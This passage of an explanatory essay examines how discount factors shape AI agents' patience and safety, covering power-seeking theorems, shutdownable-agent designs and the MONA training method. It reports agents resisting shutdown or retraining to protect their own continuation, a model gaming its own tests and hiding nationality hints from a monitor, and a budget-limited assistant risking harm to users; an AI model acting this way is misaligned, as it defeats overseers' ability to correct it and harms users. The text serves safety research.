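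The level of danger also matters, because an agent that wrongly assumes there is none loses much more of the available reward when the real hazard is high. Salvador's agents earned roughly the most when their beliefs matched the real hazard, which he set at 0.02, 0.03 or 0.12 per step. In his seven-path environment, the best path at a hazard of 0.02 is worth about 3.0 units on average. An agent that assumes no danger takes the longest path and averages 2.6, while one that assumes a hazard of 0.12 averages only 1.8. At a real hazard of 0.12, the best path is worth 1.2, but the agent that assumes no danger averages just 0.02.

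These losses don't include any harm from the correction itself. If designers think overruling an agent is as bad as taking 10 units from it, they should not overrule it when the near reward is above 89.0, because the agent would gain less than 10 units by waiting. Informing the agent does it no harm, so it can be worthwhile for much smaller gains.

Salvador also built an agent that revises its estimate of the hazard after every episode and changes its discounting to match. It did almost as well as agents that knew the hazard, even when the hazard changed over time. But it could learn from its failures because it restarted after each one. An agent that can't restart after a failure can't learn from it, so it depends on its designers' records of how often similar agents have failed.

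## How does changing the discounting change the agent's behaviour?

When designers replace a fixed discount factor γ with a realistic estimate of the agent's chance of survival, they may change its patience and also give it a reason to prevent its own ending, because the agent now takes into account that it may end.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. If it has γ = 0.99 and its model of the environment contains no risk that it will stop running, it values its future at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that does not discount but faces a 1 per cent risk of stopping at each step also values its future at 1/0.01 = 100. Suppose both agents are then offered protection that cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent. The discounting agent would give up nothing for it, because its model contains no risk to reduce and its actions cannot change γ. The other agent would expect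 1/0.001 = 1,000 units with the protection, so it would give up to 900 units to get it.

The two agents rank policies the same way only when their actions don't affect the risk, and protection does affect it. If the most likely ending is that the designers switch the agent off, protection could mean stopping them. Designers who only wanted the agent to wait for a safe reward would then have given it a motive to resist them.

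An agent can also both model the risk and discount future rewards. The table shows how much such an agent would give up to cut its risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| γ | Value of its future at 1% risk | Value at 0.1% risk | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 409.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

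Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes protection about ten times as valuable to this agent. If the agent lost 1 unit at every step instead of gaining 1, it would give up the same amounts to keep its risk high.

Designers could try to remove the agent's motive to resist shutdown by making it certain that nobody can shut it down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that the agent might discover the truth, or that the false belief might lead to other false beliefs that make it less capable. A fixed discount factor γ avoids this problem because it isn't a belief.

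### Power-seeking when γ is near 1

The agent in the example wants to survive because its designers pay it for every step. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether agents would avoid shutdown under most of the reward functions they could have. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

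Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

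γ determines how much those extra options matter. Suppose an agent can shut down or walk through a corridor to nine rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms forever. In this model, a shut-down agent keeps receiving whatever reward belongs to the shutdown state. If all the rewards are independent random numbers from the same range, an agent with γ = 0 compares only the shutdown state with the corridor, so it shuts down half the time. An agent with γ close enough to 1 ignores the corridor and shuts down only if the shutdown state beats all nine rooms, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

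In their proofs, which do not require random rewards, Turner and colleagues take any reward function that makes shutdown best and swap the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay, which makes the other state best. There are usually many such states, so the agent does best to stay on under most rearrangements of the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward usually does best to avoid the ghosts, even under reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

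Turner and colleagues' results for every γ apply only if one set of options contains an exact copy of the other, which is a demanding condition. Their result about shutdown covers many more environments, but it applies to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. For values just below 1, they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An action that leads to more power is also not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment where, at γ = 1, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only one third.

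The theorems also assume an optimal agent that can fully observe a finite environment, but trained networks are rarely optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the swapping argument to the behaviour of trained agents in new situations, but it also relies on simplifying assumptions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that swapping rewards tells us much about a real agent, because such an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearranged ones. If its designers gave shutdown the highest reward, it will shut down, however many other reward functions would have kept it running. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, so the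 danger would be easy to remove. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states much as it values shutdown. But then we could no longer predict the agent's behaviour from the number of states, as the original argument does. Thorstad also points out that an agent could avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity.

Designers therefore can't use the theorems to tell how likely a particular agent is to resist them. Thorstad's objections are weaker in the case of the agent that would give up 900 units for protection, because we know what its rewards are.

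Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 for a much stronger precaution. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) reports their view that nobody should ever develop long-term planning agents, which could plan over long periods far more effectively than people can, because such agents are especially hard to make safe. Their argument concerns ability as well as patience. Setting γ to 0.9999 in Tomasik's sidewalk program would not make it a long-term planner in this sense, but the same change to a very capable agent might. Regulators also couldn't enforce such a ban by checking γ alone, because most language models already train with γ = 1, and the length of each task determines how far ahead rewards count.

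### Short-sightedness by design

Some designers make agents less patient on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary training credits early steps with the later rewards they make possible, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and collect the reward in a later one. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. An overseer adds an approval reward for steps that seem likely to be useful later.

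In the running example, an agent with γ = 0 takes the 50 now unless the overseer rewards it with more than 50 for declining. The agent can therefore act patiently, but only where its overseer thinks patience is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence any later state or reward, so it would have no reason to give up anything for protection either.

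Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on independent tests. With MONA, its programs did worse on the model's own tests and better on the independent ones. The researchers had first told the model that it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

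In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up data in which nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the finances of a Welsh teacher more favourably than those of an English teacher with identical figures. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

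The last experiment used a simple grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera. They set these horizons as hard cut-offs instead of using γ.

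Short-sighted training helps only if the approval is a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden hints came back. MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answer to each test.

The method also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of the move would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by watching for it. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may not understand.

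### Agents that do not mind when they stop

MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence anything beyond the current step. Thornley and colleagues want agents that plan ahead but don't care how long they run. Such an agent would have preferences between courses of action that end at the same time, but none between courses that end at different times, so it would choose between those at random. Earlier theorems show that agents often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown, but Thornley and colleagues note that these theorems assume an agent can rank every pair of options, which their agent cannot do.

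They tested the idea with agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, the game ends after 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds another 4. The most valuable coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. An ordinary agent would learn to press the button. To prevent this, the researchers make the agent play a series of games, and reward a coin of value c in game i with:

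λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

N is the number of earlier games in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in a game of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that penalises repetition and is unrelated to γ. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent's first game was short. If it collects everything available in its second game, it earns about 0.95 for another short game and 1.05 for a long one.

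The agent cannot tell how many games it has played, so it can't alternate between game lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in the time available. Their agents learned to do both in simple grids, and did not need many more games than ordinary agents to become good at collecting coins.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used the method on neural networks, including two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reported that the behaviour carried over beyond training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes these agents' scores on the grids as near-optimal, but notes that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the game. An agent that collects a coin worth 2 in a short game can get full marks even though it could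 have had 3 by staying longer.

If the method works as intended, the agent that earned 1 unit per step would give up no reward to reduce its risk of ending, even with γ = 1. Thornley and colleagues still use γ for its ordinary purpose, to make agents finish tasks sooner. Designers could then make an agent more patient without making it more inclined to keep itself running. But choosing randomly between fixed lengths does not guarantee this. When the agent is unsure when each option will end, the argument depends on further conditions, which Thornley and colleagues expect advanced agents to meet.

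A simpler proposal is a shutdown timer, which gives the agent goals that make it prefer to be off after a set time. Thornley and colleagues think there may be no time limit both long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough for it to be safe.

### Making an agent less patient

Tomasik's argument can justify making an agent less patient only if the agent overestimates its chance of surviving. MONA and Thornley's method are instead meant to protect people.

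If the agent's rewards matter morally, this protection may harm the agent. In the earlier choice between two streams of reward, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 would make the agent choose the early stream and receive 100 fewer units in total. An agent that is indifferent to how long it runs could lose more. If it receives 1 unit per step, it has no preference between running for 100 steps and running for 1,000, but a temporally neutral evaluator would count the shorter run as a loss of 900 units.

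Designers can't call such a change a favour to the agent. They need the kind of justification a government has for quarantine, which restricts people who may have done nothing wrong because they could endanger others. Quarantine is justified only if the danger is real and milder measures would not work. Changing a very capable agent with access to its own servers might meet that standard, but changing the sidewalk program does not.

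Making an agent more patient can also endanger people, so designers who raise γ for the agent's sake have to show both that the agent benefits and that the change is safe for everyone else. Designers who lower γ for safety have to show that the danger is serious enough to justify the agent's loss. Owners often gain from patient agents, so they are more likely to be biased in favour of raising γ.

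Designers have more freedom before an agent exists. If they expect it to become dangerous when it plans far ahead, they should therefore give it a short horizon from the start instead of shortening the horizon later.

### Nothing left to lose

A short horizon can create dangers of its own. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, so it can't lose more than it has left, but the person it works for may have to bear the rest of the damage.

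In their example, an AI assistant begins with some amount of a user's goodwill and can respond in three ways. A satisfied user is worth 10 units, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The table shows what the assistant expects from each response when it has 10 units of goodwill and one round left.

| Response | Possible results | Expected reward, all losses counted | Expected reward if it can lose at most 10 |
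|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The user is better off with the moderate answer, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. If many rounds remain, the assistant has future rewards to protect, so it prefers to ask for more detail at first and build up goodwill slowly. With a large enough budget, it can ignore the danger and give the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with little budget left becomes reckless near the end and can become overcautious when many rounds remain. The user wants neither behaviour, and both can arise without anyone giving the agent a preference about risk.

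An agent with γ = 0 always acts like the assistant with one round left. With 10 units left, it would choose the extremely detailed answer every time, unless an overseer's approval counted against that choice. Designers can also create a problem by truthfully telling an agent that they will stop it soon. This corrects the agent's excessive patience, but it also removes the agent's reason to avoid a disaster whose consequences would come after it has been stopped.

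Harsher penalties do not solve the problem. The assistant already ignores most of the penalty of 100 for harming the user, so raising it to 1,000 changes nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding an alternative that cannot lead to the bad result. With one round left, the assistant asks for more detail if the reward for a neutral user rises from 1 to more than 9. This prevents the disaster, but the user gets a question instead of the moderate answer they would have preferred. To get the moderate answer by the same method, designers would have to reward the assistant for dissatisfying people.

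The other remedy is a longer horizon. An agent that expects many more rounds loses more if it has to stop, so it takes fewer risks. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by how much safer the cautious action is. In one example, the agent stops taking the risky action once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

Patience makes this agent more careful, while the earlier examples suggest that it can also make an agent harder to switch off. Both effects come from the agent's interest in continuing to run. Which effect matters more depends on whether the agent can best protect its future by pleasing people or by escaping their control. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent reasons perfectly, knows all the probabilities and has only one resource to protect. Their results therefore show that the conflict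 can arise, but not how often it does in practice.

### Would the agent accept the change?

Changing an agent's discount factor, γ, usually makes the agent worse off by the weights it currently gives to future rewards, so an agent that understood the change would refuse it. The exceptions include time-inconsistent agents that would give up some reward to be held to their plans.

How hard an agent would resist a change to its discounting depends on how patient it already is. Suppose that every 100 steps, forever, an agent chooses between a reward of 50 now and a reward of 100 after 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the 50 by 13.4 units each time. If its designers made it patient enough to wait, it would lose about 21 units in total, discounted at its current rate, so it would sacrifice at most that much now to stop them. An agent with γ = 0.999 prefers to wait by 40.5 units each time,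 and would sacrifice up to about 425 units now to avoid becoming impatient.

The difference is even larger if the change is delayed. With a delay of 500 steps, the impatient agent would give up only 0.14 units to prevent the change, while the patient agent would still give up about 258. Designers may therefore find it easy to make an agent more patient but hard to reverse the change, which is a reason to raise γ slowly. They could also get the impatient agent to agree by offering it a little over 21 units in advance.

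Standard reinforcement learners can't resist in this way, because they don't represent their own γ or their designers' plans to change it. Large language models can read about such plans, but nobody has written down their preferences, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what they would resist.

Recent experiments show that some models resist shutdown, which is a related kind of interference. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish which found, according to its title, that unfinished tasks "induce shutdown resistance" in some leading language models. An agent does not need to be very patient to resist for this reason. If an agent with γ = 0.99 will earn 100 units for finishing a task in 10 steps, it values that reward at 90.4 and loses all of it if somebody shuts the agent down now. Raising γ to 0.999 only increases the loss to 99.0.

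Whether a model resists shutdown is weak evidence of whether it would resist a change to its goals. A model that objects to shutdown because it wants to finish its task might accept new preferences that still let it finish, and a model that allows shutdown might object to retraining if it expected its altered successor to undo its work. Researchers could test resistance to a change in discounting directly by telling one copy of a model that further training will make it more patient, telling another that the training will leave its time preferences alone, and seeing whether the first tries harder to avoid the training.
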